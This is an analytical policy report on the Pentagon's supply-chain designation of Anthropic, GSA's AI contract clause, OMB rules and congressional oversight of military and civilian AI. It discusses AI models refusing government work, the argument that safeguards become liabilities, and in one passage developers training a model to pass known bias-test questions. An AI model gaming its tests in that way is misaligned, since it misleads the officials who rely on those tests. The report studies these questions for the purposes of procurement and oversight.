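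A harder case is an engineer who uses Claude to write the radar's software. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software, even for a national security system. The department said the Pentagon could forbid this, but would need some other authority. The designation the D.C. Circuit left in force seems to reach further. MeriTalk reports that defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so the engineer probably should not use it for the radar.

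Hegseth's post covered the airport radar and the accounts department, but the government conceded that no statute authorised this part of his order, and Lin ruled it unlawful. He also could not easily have banned Claude across the civilian government. A Lawfare analysis found that such a ban under the 2018 act would require separate orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, and neither appeared to have issued one.

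Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon may bar contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, but not from using it for anything else.

In practice, military and civilian work are harder to separate. The radar firm would need separate tools, accounts and training for its military and civilian staff, and a single mistake could put its biggest contract at risk. Dropping Claude altogether would be simpler. Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for civilian work at the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated, before the injunction limited the damage, that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A threat can still drive customers away before the government admits it had no power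 to make it.

### The end of Claude at the Pentagon

The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 1 September 2026. Officials were still moving classified work to other models that month, and by early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

Its replacements include Grok, which was already running in Maven during the war with Iran, and models from the other companies with agreements for classified networks.

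The break may not be complete. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude, Michael said it did not do so for war, supply-chain activities or the things the company refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Claude Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth declared its maker a risk. In May, Michael described Mythos as a "separate national security moment" because it is so good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

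Anthropic's limits therefore held in the sense that it refused to sell Claude without them and the government never carried out its threat to compel a sale, so no court has tested whether it could. But the Pentagon sought the same uses from a rival. Anthropic attracted investors despite the exclusion, raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an account of the dispute in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

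### Whether a safeguard becomes a liability

The 17 former national security officials who supported Anthropic in October warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes safeguards a liability. A developer that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders also creates evidence that the model may not obey, and the court held Claude's past refusals against it, among other things. A rival that skips this training creates less of that evidence. Developers who want government work would therefore have a reason to build less cautious models, or at least to say less about their caution.

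Defenders of the ruling reply that it concerns unreliable supply rather than safety. A commander who cannot predict when a tool will refuse has good reason to avoid it, whatever the developer's motives. The ruling does not stop a company from selling a cautious model to hospitals or banks, or from offering the Pentagon safeguards that the Pentagon has agreed to.

The reply reasonably describes what a buyer needs, but it is incomplete as a description of the law after September. Every frontier developer trains its own models and could alter the next one, so on Katsas's reading any of them could qualify as a risk, including OpenAI, which runs its own filters on the Pentagon's requests. The statute doesn't distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic, so the secretary decides which of them is a risk. A developer can therefore protect itself by staying on good terms with him, which is a very different incentive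 from making its model more reliable.

Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses against the company when it urged the D.C. Circuit in November not to reopen the case. A company that publishes its model's failures helps its customers use the model safely. If those publications become grounds for excluding the company, its lawyers will advise it to publish less, and the Pentagon will know less about what it is buying.

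The strength of this effect is unknown, because no one has shown that a developer removed a safeguard in response to the ruling. OpenAI even tightened its surveillance clause after the designation, under public pressure. But contractors are worried enough to go to court. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and a similar group told Lin that its members feared the same treatment without any prior findings or process.

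### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could apply to any software supplier in the country.

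Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court has since declined to revisit another such ruling, a panel decision on fast-track deportations. Lotshaw (2026) reported this on 2 December in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*. The court had not announced a decision on Anthropic's request by then.

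A win for Anthropic would not return Claude to Maven, because the Pentagon could still decline to buy it. Contractors could again choose to use Claude in their Pentagon work, unless the Pentagon prohibited it in their contracts.

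## What procurement terms can secure

Few government offices will negotiate with an AI developer as the Pentagon did. Civilian agencies can buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, on standard terms that GSA writes. On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI. After industry objected, GSA published a heavily revised draft in June and issued a final version on 28 September.

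Procurement safeguards are conditions a government attaches to a purchase to keep the system safe and accountable. A supplier must accept them to make the sale, and the government can set them without a vote in the legislature. They can cover details such as how much warning an agency gets before a model changes. But the rights they create belong to the buyer, so they help an agency that wants its system to work well much more than they protect a person the agency intends to harm.

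### Three versions of one clause

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a model "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

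Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, though. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the rule would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering. A developer might therefore have had to switch off a filter, which engineers can adjust for a single customer. It could have kept a refusal trained into the model, although outsiders find such refusals hard to inspect.

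GSA dropped both terms in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it.

Lawyers disagree about the second change. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) still lists a "no refusals" requirement among the core obligations in the June draft. Pullin and colleagues are the better guide, because they compare the drafts term by term and cite the paragraph that replaced the old licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also reports that GSA withdrew the sweeping licence, but that doesn't settle whether the "no refusals" requirement remains.

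FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* does not mention either term returning in September. The table also draws on a legal analysis of the final clause from Mondaq (2026) and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, irrevocable for the length of the contract | Purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported return to the March licence |
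| Refusals based on developer policy | Prohibited, but no duty to retrain the model | Prohibition removed | No reported return of the prohibition |
| Precedence | Clause prevails over conflicting policies and commercial agreements | Clause overrides commercial agreements | Still overrides them, but gives way to law, regulation and mandatory contract clauses |
| Human oversight and traceability | Means to oversee and intervene; summary of steps, choice of model and sources | Means to oversee and trace; auditable summary from input to output | "Commercially reasonable means" to oversee, intervene and trace; summary of recorded steps |
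| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days of finding a change that weakens guardrails or increases bias; reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' trial of a major new version | 30 days before a planned material change; 7 days for one that may increase bias or raise safety concerns | Within 7 days for a change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, then daily updates | 72 hours, including incidents elsewhere in the supply chain | 72 hours if the incident affects the model and may affect government data; also 72 hours for known material breaches of the clause |
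| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | Same | "At any time" |
| Bias tests | Government may run its own tests; supplier makes "commercial efforts" to meet the Unbiased AI Principles | Same tests; supplier must "ensure" it meets the principles | Same right to test; supplier makes "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Source | GSA | Pullin and colleagues; Mondaq; FedScoop | Mondaq; FedScoop; MeriTalk |

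The government gained most from the change to the suspension terms. Both drafts let an agency suspend a model until the supplier had fixed a performance problem, but the final wording doesn't require a problem. This broader power makes sense when a fault is dangerous, because an official who sees claims going wrong shouldn't have to prove a breach of contract before switching the system off.

The traceability term requires less than its name suggests. MeriTalk reports that the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, which need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An official might learn that the model opened three medical reports before ranking a claim, but not why it gave one report more weight than another. GSA was realistic not to require more, because suppliers cannot yet reliably explain a model's internal reasoning.

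GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that covers a whole group of contracts. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. The clause applies to GSA solicitations issued since 19 October. Contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, may add it to an existing contract but don't have to, and if they do, the supplier must receive something in return. An agency could therefore use a model it bought in 2025 for years without these terms.

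### Room for a usage policy

It is unclear how the final clause affects a developer's usage policy. The clause still overrides the supplier's commercial agreements, which GSA's regulations define to include terms of service and user licences, and developers commonly make their usage policies part of those terms.

In the March draft, the override applied "in the event of a conflict". If the final clause works the same way, it overrides a usage policy only where the two contradict each other. A developer's ban on surveillance would have contradicted two rules in the March draft, the licence for any lawful purpose and the prohibition on refusals. Those rules are gone, and none of the reported terms directly contradicts such a ban. The June licence even helped developers, because an agency that buys only commercially available features gets the model with its ordinary refusals.

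An agency could still get round a developer's usage policy. A contracting officer could describe the work so broadly that it includes a banned use, or negotiate an any-lawful-use term for a particular order. The agency could also suspend a model that refuses too often, which would put commercial pressure on the developer without changing the policy. GSA no longer strikes out usage policies in advance, but it has left them to negotiation. A developer that wants to be sure of a limit should therefore have the contracting officer write it into the order.

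### What an agency must do before using the model

GSA's clause governs the sale, but memoranda from OMB, the White House budget office, mainly determine whether an agency may then use the system. OMB issued two of these memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality and likely effects on people. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and make sure a person can intervene. People harmed by a decision must have a way to appeal, and the agency should seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices,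 and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary, which lets outsiders question a weak justification. But the officer answers to the head of the agency, who may be the person who wants the system, and the agency head and OMB both answer to the president. A limited pilot can also avoid the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it.

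An official who wants to avoid the minimum practices may not need a waiver, because the practices don't apply to a system the agency considers low-impact. Managers at the Small Business Administration considered their loan-fraud tool low-impact.

It isn't clear how many agencies met the deadline. Brookings found gaps in agencies' reports on high-impact uses, but those reports come from the 2025 inventory, which covers the year before, so the gaps show how much agencies still had to do by April, not how much they did. Some agencies may have done the testing without documenting it, but that doesn't satisfy M-25-21, which requires them to document the practices. The 2026 inventory should show more.

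M-25-22 is meant to ensure that an agency's contracts allow it to follow these practices. An agency cannot monitor a model, for instance, if the supplier's terms forbid testing it. OMB also tells agencies to protect their data, to bar suppliers from using non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. The GSA clause addresses many of the same issues for purchases made through GSA.

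The third memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), carries out an executive order by President Trump against what he calls "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, which are to answer factual questions truthfully and to be ideologically neutral. It also directs agencies to obtain documents from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy. OMB therefore expects suppliers to have such policies, which fits the view that GSA's final clause leaves room for them.

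### Sorting disability claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 disability claims a week and buys a language model to sort them. Strong claims go straight to a caseworker, incomplete ones go back for more evidence, and about 2,000 weak-looking ones go into a queue that takes nine months. An integrator built the product on another company's model. Caseworkers still make every final decision.

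A person who is unable to work can lose their home after nine months without money, and the model's output is the main reason for the delay. The agency should therefore treat the system as high-impact and follow the minimum practices, even though the system only puts claims in order. The agency could begin by running the model on old claims whose correct outcome is known, including those that claimants won on appeal.

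Suppose the developer replaces the model after six months, and testing shows that the new version makes fewer mistakes overall but more on claims based on mental illness.

| Claims per week | Errors with the old version | Errors with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness: 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| All other claims: 8,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Total: 10,000 | 800 | 600 |

The final clause requires the contractor to report a change that materially degrades performance. A contractor that checked only total errors would see that they had fallen by a quarter, and could honestly report nothing. It might not even know about the change. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor integrating another company's model may depend on that company for information about changes, although the contractor remains responsible under the clause. If the contractor noticed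 the problem but took the full seven days to report it, the system would missort the claims of another 200 people with mental illness during that time.

The March draft had a more useful term for this situation, under which contractors would make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days with a major new version before the old one became unavailable. That would be enough time to run the same past claims through both versions and compare the results by type of disability. An agency can still negotiate this term for its own order, and also require the old version to stay in use until the new one passes. The agency would probably have to pay extra, and a developer that retires its models quickly might refuse.

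Another kind of error could be present from the first day. Suppose the model takes a long gap in medical treatment as a sign that an illness is mild. Some claimants have gaps because they couldn't afford a doctor, so the model sends poorer people to the slow queue.

None of the reporting duties clearly covers this. The 72-hour rule on security incidents applies to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of government data, and here the medical files are intact. The contractor must report a known material breach of the clause, but there may be no breach if it made reasonable efforts to build an accurate model and failed. The summary of steps might show a caseworker that the model processed the treatment history, but the caseworker cannot identify a pattern from a single file.

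The agency therefore has to look for the pattern itself. If staff fully review 400 random claims from the slow queue and find 60 that should have gone straight to a caseworker, about 15 percent of that queue has been misrouted. With a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, that is 230 to 370 people a week. Comparing the 60 claims with the rest by diagnosis, income and treatment gaps would probably show the cause. At two hours a file, the review would take 800 hours, or a 40-hour week for 20 caseworkers. The final clause lets the agency run its own tests, and M-25-21 requires it to monitor the system, but the agency has to find the staff.

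The agency can then suspend the model, provided it still has enough staff to sort claims by hand. If it has cut those jobs, as Michigan did when it introduced MiDAS, suspending it will delay the strong claims too, and managers will be tempted to leave the model running. An agency should include the cost of a manual fallback when it estimates how much the model will save.

Claimants in the wrong queue will also need the agency to find and reconsider their claims. They aren't parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. M-25-21 entitles them to a way to appeal, but they may never find out that a model caused the delay.

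### When the agency changes the purpose

In a third scenario, a new agency head wants the same model to score every claimant for likely fraud, using bank records and social media posts as well as medical files. Some fraud checks are legitimate, and a disability programme without any would soon lose public support. But such a score could also single out people for having an unusual illness or attending a protest.

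The March draft would have given the contractor little ground to object. Fraud detection is a lawful government purpose, and the draft would have barred the model from refusing the work on the basis of the developer's discretionary policies.

Under the June licence, a contract for sorting claims would not cover fraud scoring unless its scope mentioned it. Standard federal terms for commercial purchases require both sides to agree in writing to a change in the contract, so the contractor could object, ask for new tests or refuse. However, most contractors want to keep their customers, and the agency could buy a fraud tool from someone else. The agency's request would still create a written record that an investigator or court may read later.

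The agency might change the system's purpose without asking, and the contractor might never find out. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which the supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the June draft kept limits on human access. These limits protect claimants' private records, such as psychiatric reports, but they also make it less likely that anyone outside the agency will notice a change of purpose. An automatic filter might flag the fraud work, but the developer's staff could have trouble investigating it. Logs that record the purpose of each batch of work would help if outside auditors could read them.

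M-25-21 would require new tests and a new impact assessment for fraud scoring if the agency accepted that the scoring was high-impact. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 offers firmer protection where it applies, because a contracting officer cannot waive it. The Act generally prevents a federal agency from cutting off benefits just because a computerised comparison of records flagged someone. Staff must first verify the information independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. The Act was written for comparisons between sets of records, so it may not cover a score based on social media posts.

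An agency can also comply with every procurement term and still misuse the model. It could test the fraud score, keep perfect logs, report each security incident and publish an impact assessment, while using the score to harass people who criticised the government. Procurement terms can make the agency obtain a new order and more signatures, which takes time and gives more people a chance to object. Preventing the misuse altogether requires a law that prohibits it and somebody outside the agency who can enforce that law.

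### Purchases outside these rules

Most of the military systems described so far fall outside this framework. M-25-21 and M-25-22 exempt national security systems, meaning those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. GSA's clause applies to GSA's contracting offices, and the Pentagon has its own. The clause might apply if the Pentagon bought a model through GSA, but it would not automatically apply to the contracts behind Maven.

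The Pentagon also buys many prototypes through agreements that federal law calls "other transactions". Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies that don't want to follow ordinary procurement rules. Most of those rules don't apply, so the two sides can negotiate nearly every term. The Pentagon used them for its 2025 prototype deals with frontier developers.

This freedom can produce strong safeguards. OpenAI says it secured cloud-only access and control over its own filters in its agreement with the Pentagon, and GSA's clause gives a developer neither. But the terms depend on what one supplier asks for and what one official accepts, and the public may never see them. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without another competition. Terms written for a small trial may then govern a system with thousands of users, unless someone renegotiates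 them.

The buyer can also give up much of its protection under the ordinary rules. The March draft allowed an agency and its supplier to rewrite the paragraphs on licences, data handling, portability and model changes for a particular order. The June draft removed that option but still let a contracting officer authorise adjustments in writing. The final clause lets the officer agree to government data leaving approved services. Separately, the agency's chief AI officer can waive the tests in M-25-21.

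Agencies sometimes need to waive a protection, such as a 30-day trial of a new version when the old one has a serious security hole. But the officials who grant the waiver may be under pressure to launch the system. For high-impact systems, OMB could require a second signature from outside the agency, and could make the agency publish its reasons before a non-urgent waiver takes effect.

### Cost and deterred suppliers

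GSA accepted many of the objections suppliers raised in 2026. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in June but asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties. CGP (2026), another trade group, objected that the clause departed from normal commercial practice and worked against the administration's aim of buying more commercial AI. In September, GSA exempted suppliers' internal office tools and narrowed the duty to report incidents.

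The software industry group BSA usefully suggested requiring contracting officers to tailor the clause to each contract. Eight hundred hours of checks would be excessive for a tool that drafts press releases, but reasonable for a system that sorts half a million disability claims a year. The final clause doesn't distinguish the two, because it applies whenever a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. OMB's high-impact test does distinguish them, so GSA could keep the basic data protections for every model and add stricter terms on testing, parallel trials and advance notice only for high-impact uses.

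Suppliers also objected to the duties that a main contractor must pass on to other companies. Under the earlier drafts, these duties could apply to a developer that had no contract with the government and, as Pullin and colleagues point out, might not know it was supporting federal work. PSC called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. In the final clause, GSA limited the duties to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had urged.

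GSA also exempted fully open models from the terms on foreign control. Developers of these models publish the code and training data as well as the weights. According to FedScoop, models aren't exempt if their developers publish only the weights. This could make it harder for an agency to run an open-weight model itself, as Grogan proposes, though GSA has reason to be cautious because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

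The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still believes that parts of the final clause "could hamper technology companies from participating", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. So far, at least one developer with firm views on its own terms seems willing to sell. In October, the month the clause took effect, Anthropic announced its new agreement to supply civilian agencies. A company that large can afford lawyers to handle the paperwork, so its decision is weak evidence about small suppliers.

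Losing a supplier is not always bad. A company that cannot tell a benefits agency when its model has changed should not be sorting disability claims. GSA should worry more about losing a small firm that has a reliable product but cannot afford to prove it.

### Political leverage

A government that can suspend a model or fail it on a test can also use those powers to influence what the model tells people. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" language. But contractors must still provide documents related to those principles on request. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says could mean very different things to different people.

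An official who disliked a model's answers about vaccines or an election could call them ideological and suspend the model. The supplier might then change the answers for all its customers, since maintaining a separate government version costs money. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that even the milder duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with a political agenda.

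The government can normally end a commercial contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, so the right to suspend adds less power than it seems to. But suspension is quicker than termination, and easier to use as a threat because the government can reverse it. The government also has good reasons to test for bias, since a claims model that favoured one party's voters would be unacceptable, and an agency might discover the bias only by running its own tests.

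BSA wanted GSA to test AI models with widely available methods instead of undisclosed government standards, so that suppliers would know what they had to achieve. But a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. The June draft offered a partial compromise by requiring the government to reveal its benchmarks if it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a supplier. GSA could go further by publishing the categories and scoring rules in advance, keeping the questions secret until it has used them, and releasing the questions after any suspension based on the results. Outsiders could then see whether a model failed because its answers were false or because they were unwelcome.

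Because the clause is a class deviation, GSA could also rescind it or replace it with something closer to the March draft. GSA has promised formal rulemaking, with another period for public comment. A final regulation would be harder to reverse, since GSA would generally have to seek public comment on any later change before adopting it.

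## Whether oversight bodies can check a deployment

An agency can negotiate excellent terms when it buys a model but never use them. Its managers may not want to pay for the tests, or its head may be the person misusing the system. Somebody outside the office that ordered the deployment then has to find the problem and act on it. The oversight bodies that do this work include legislatures, auditors, inspectors, independent testers and courts.

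An oversight body can check an AI deployment only if it learns that the system is in use, understands how it works, has the power to stop it, and is independent of the people who ordered it. No American body meets all four conditions.

| Body | Can it learn of the deployment? | Can it understand the system? | Can it stop it? | Is it independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Often, through required reports, hearings and subpoenas | Partly; they have few technical staff and rely on GAO and outside experts | Only through Congress as a whole, which can pass a law or withhold money | Yes, but a majority may go easy on a president of its own party |
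| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Usually; it has a legal right to most agency records, with gaps for intelligence | Yes; it employs technologists and has a framework for auditing AI | No; it recommends | Yes; it works for Congress |
| Inspectors general | Usually, within their own agency; the defense secretary can block some inquiries | Varies from office to office | No; they recommend | Partly; the president can remove them |
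| Pentagon's operational test office | Yes for major weapons; some software falls outside its remit | Yes for weapons, but with half its former staff | It can delay a major weapon's tests and full production, but cannot ban its use | Partly; its director answers to the defense secretary |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Only for programmes against terrorism | Yes, when it has enough members | No; it advises | By design, but Trump removed three of its members |
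| Courts | Only if somebody sues | Through expert evidence | Yes | Yes, though judges often defer on national security |

Congress and the courts can stop a system, but they usually learn about it late. Inspectors and testers can see it much earlier, but officials can legally ignore their reports.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office from 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated other offices' work. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the military has tested it under realistic conditions and this office has reported the results. But the Pentagon can buy software by a separate route, under which even a very expensive programme doesn't count as major. A targeting tool could therefore spread through the armed forces without such a report.

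Congress has protected some of the teams that attack the military's own systems to find weaknesses. Under the 2026 defense act, the defense secretary cannot eliminate these teams without first giving Congress a formal certification. The protected teams support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

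Inspectors general have kept their powers but lost some of their job security. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them. The Pentagon inspector general's office still investigated Defense Secretary Hegseth, and reported in December 2025 that he had broken department rules by using a personal phone and the messaging app Signal to share details of a military strike. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. By law, the defense secretary can halt an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.

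The privacy board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one member. A judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July 2025. Even a full board would have had a narrow role in the location-data example, because its remit is counterterrorism and an office that profiles people who attended a march might not describe its work that way.

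In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was listening to them. Someone an AI system had secretly profiled would face the same obstacle. Even when judges hear a challenge, they may defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

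### Asking the companies

A congressional committee that gets no answer from the Pentagon can ask the developer, which often knows more about the model. Trump made this harder on 20 November 2026. Higham (2026), in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, reports that federal contractors and subcontractors must now notify the White House of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

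Contractors must coordinate their "appropriate responses" with the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). That same week, the White House counsel told agencies to get his approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

The White House says it is protecting private companies from harassment and confidential deliberations from exposure. Executive privilege exists for the second purpose, though courts have never treated it as absolute. If a committee asked OpenAI for its model's error rates and for the emails in which Pentagon officials asked for fewer refusals, the emails might be privileged, but the error rates probably wouldn't be, since they come from the company's own tests. The order covers requests for either, however, and a supplier that depends on Pentagon contracts will think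 carefully before sending anything the White House would rather withhold.

A committee can respond with a subpoena, which would force the company to choose between contempt of Congress and losing its contracts. Democrats will control the committees from January, and The Legal 500 reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments from the first two years of Trump's term. The order may also obstruct GAO's auditors, because they work for Congress and officials could argue that their questions are congressional requests.

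### Reports the 2026 defence act requires

Congress can also require the Pentagon to report without waiting for a request. The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires reports on autonomous weapons, AI models already in use and preparations for more advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues list the deadlines.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
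|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify Congress when it waives the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon | 30 days after each waiver | None required; notices go to committees |
| 1533 | Form a team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 | None required; the Pentagon briefs committees |
| 1533 | Finish a standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
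| 1535 | Form a steering committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 | No public sign of it by 30 June |
| 1535 | Send Congress the committee's report | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The public record does not show whether the Pentagon delivered anything on time. The act did not require the department to announce that it had formed the steering committee, so the lack of an announcement does not establish a failure. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the work going.

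Section 1061 gives the clearest information. The notice it requires must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the Pentagon expects it to last, though secret details can go in an annex. But a notice that arrives 30 days later may be too late to affect a war as fast as the one with Iran. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send another notice if it extends a waiver. A separate annual report on autonomous weapons runs until 2029, but it might omit waivers from earlier years. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

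Section 1533 is closer to a real check on reliability. It requires the team to set standards for performance, testing and security, and to decide how closely to examine a model based on the risk of its final use. Congress let the Pentagon decide what a model must achieve to pass. That is sensible for a technology that changes monthly, but it means that a lax framework would also comply with the law.

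The act requires assessments only of major systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department. It would therefore cover a popular tool for formatting memos but not a model that helps 40 officers prepare nuclear options. The first assessments are also not due until about two years after the act's passage. If the Pentagon adopted a new model every month, it could go through about 24 before then.

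The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the steering committee, but it has no staff or budget of its own. It must plan how to evaluate and control AI systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It only has to meet every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. It then continues until the end of 2027 with no further deadline, so Congress will have to ask what it is doing.

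Congress can enforce deadlines by restricting funds. Section 1509 of the same act limits funding for a project to connect the armed forces' command systems until the defense secretary supplies a framework for guiding the investment and measuring progress. Neither Basumallik and colleagues nor the Congressional Research Service describes a similar condition on the AI assessments or the steering committee. Withholding part of Maven's budget until the Pentagon had assessed Maven would give officials a much stronger reason to finish the assessment.

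### What the 2027 bill would add

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over lawmakers' concerns. The FY2027 bill would give Congress more information, but it would also put some of Hegseth's push for speed into law.

The most useful proposal is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents. Suppose a targeting tool marks a clinic as a barracks and an officer catches the mistake before anyone fires. This would count as an incident because the definition includes behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The officer's unit would report it to an official chosen by the defense secretary. That official would decide whether it needed a local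 response, one from the programme that runs the tool, or one across the whole department. For incidents in the most serious category, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place before continuing to use the tool.

The bill would prohibit retaliation against soldiers, civilian staff and contractors for reports made in good faith. This protection matters because the department's secretary has promised to pursue people who block progress. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and any recurring faults.

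An event like the Minab strike might still go unreported. If staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, Palantir could say there was no incident because its software did nothing unintended. The bill also covers exploitable weaknesses and "systemic" issues in an AI system or a related component, which might include two databases that don't share records. The definition would be clearer if it also included cases in which people relied on the system for something it wasn't built to do.

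Section 1512 would put Hegseth's target into law by creating a framework for deploying new models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to comply with existing testing requirements and include a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status, which would help an investigator. But the annual report to Congress would measure progress towards the 30-day goal, so Congress would have to ask separately how many of the models worked.

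Section 1513 would also require the Pentagon's updated policy on autonomous weapons to set rules for approving and testing AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences a decision to use force. The policy would therefore cover tools like Maven even when a person makes the final choice. The Pentagon would tell Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. It wouldn't have to pause anything while it wrote the policy.

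The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a central repository for incident reports. Its bill would have GAO examine the Pentagon's nondisclosure agreements and whistleblower protections. It would also require the Pentagon to assess whether reliance on AI is eroding the skills soldiers need, which would affect how well they can check the AI's output.

These provisions come from the committees' May and June drafts. Negotiators were still working on a combined bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). He hoped to pass it with a government funding bill before money ran out on 11 December, but the parties were still arguing over whether to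 cut off funds for the war with Iran.

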